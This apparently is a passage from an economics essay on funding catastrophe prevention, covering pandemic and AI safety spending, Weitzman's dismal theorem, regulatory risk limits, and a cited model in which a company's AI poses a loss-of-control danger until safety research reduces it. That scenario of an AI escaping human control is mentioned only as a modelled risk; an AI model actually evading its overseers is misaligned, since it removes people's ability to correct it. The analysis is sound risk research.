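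Current international funding looks small beside that. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which has supported preparedness in poorer countries since 2022, reports nearly $3 billion in total pledges and says its $1.4 billion in grants has drawn in another $10.1 billion from other international sources and the countries themselves. In the United States, a federal report estimated that medical defenses and preparedness need an additional $66.9 billion through fiscal year 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' summary, *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026).

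According to REPPARE (2026), a University of Leeds project, an earlier G20 panel asked for at least $34 billion a year in extra spending and promised a return of 300 to one. That return would be about $10 trillion a year, or 20 times the expected loss that Fan and colleagues calculated for influenza. The request is easier to defend than the promised return, because the output that the IMF expected the world to lose to COVID-19 would cover $34 billion a year for four centuries.

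Spending on AI safety is smaller but growing much faster. The main philanthropic funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double-counting. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. By September 2026 it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year, up from $65 million in all of 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

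Britain plans to give its AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, according to the budget of its technology ministry, DSIT. The largest gap in the figures is what AI companies spend on safety. Gan assumes that a developer devotes 5% of its computing power to it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years.

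Excluding the companies' spending, the known total for 2026 is around $2 billion, about 2% of Jones's $100 billion. Spending may be this low partly because nobody who pays for safety gets all the benefit. Gilson quotes Jones comparing the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer keeps going because the others would continue even if it stopped. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

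Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, propose another reason, which also applies to pandemics. Preventing extinction is an investment in the future, and people have less reason to invest in the future if they think humanity may not last. They may therefore want to pay less to prevent extinction when it seems more likely.

### When the expected loss is infinite

All this accounting assumes that the expected loss is finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that it might not be, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. The theorem requires two conditions. The probability of disasters must fall slowly as they get worse, which Weitzman thought was normal for a danger that people know only from limited data. An extra dollar must also become more valuable without limit as people get poorer.

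Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that divides everyone's income by 10, a 0.1% chance of one that divides it by 100, a 0.01% chance of one that divides it by 1,000, and so on. Under a common assumption, which Jones also uses, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen tenfold, and 10,000 times as much after a hundredfold fall. A dollar set aside for the first disaster is then worth 1% × 100, or 1 dollar today. A dollar set aside for the second is worth 10 dollars, for the third 100, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this calculation implies that society should give up almost everything it has for a little protection against the worst case.

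Few economists take the dismal theorem literally. William Nordhaus replied that it depends on what happens to the value of a dollar as consumption approaches zero, where nobody has any evidence. People also accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits, so they can't place infinite value on survival. If the value of a life is finite, so is the worst possible loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8.3 billion people would be a loss of $83,000 trillion.

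Other economists pointed out that cutting off the distribution at some maximum loss also makes the answer finite, though Corral's work on epidemics showed how much the choice of maximum can matter. Fan and colleagues used a family of curves whose average is always finite. Their tail exponent works out at 1.33, about twice Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62.

An infinite expected loss would also be useless for setting budgets, because if AI, pandemics and asteroids all had one, the theorem couldn't show how to divide money among them. Weitzman himself concluded more modestly that the results of cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on assumptions about extremes that nobody has observed.

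Counting everyone who might live in the future causes a similar problem. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that doing so would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which no democratic government could accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on the present generation, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. The break-even table supports their view for a 1% risk, but only if the spending actually reduces the risk.

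### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators can also set a maximum risk and require companies to stay below it. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of accidental death. Its working target is less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

British safety regulators combine limits with cost-benefit reasoning. They consider an industrial risk of death to a member of the public intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever the benefits, and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit for one site is 1 in 5,000 a year. The AI panel's forecast probability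 of a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is nearly 200 times that limit, although the forecast covers the whole world and includes misuse.

Gan analyzes a limit on AI risk proposed by the AI Futures Project. Outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each leading company creates, and no company could exceed, for example, 1% a month. At that limit, one company would create a risk of 11% a year, and three would create a risk of 30%. A nuclear regulator would close a plant long before its risk got that high. The limit looks strict only when compared with the project's own example of unrestricted development, in which the risk is 75% over 18 months.

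Whether a company could meet such a cap depends on how well safety research works, which is also the unknown in Jones's model. In Gan's scenario, which concerns loss of control, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 17 months to reduce the danger to the cap. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet the cap without delaying AI by more than a year, which might let a rival overtake the company. At slightly higher productivity, Gan's safest plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

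Risk limits and cost-benefit analysis lead to the most different conclusions when safety research doesn't work. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is then zero, because companies build the AI anyway. Under a limit, they would have to stop. In an earlier paper, Jones examined whether to build AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who care little about risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for that growth. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, though even they might accept about 25% if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates. A fixed limit doesn't account for such benefits, so more people could die if it delayed AI that would have cured cancer.

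A limit also needs a number that somebody can check. Reactor engineers can calculate such a number from the failure rates of parts. But METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would even reveal a risk above "low", so an assessor today couldn't tell whether an AI company was above or below 1% a month.
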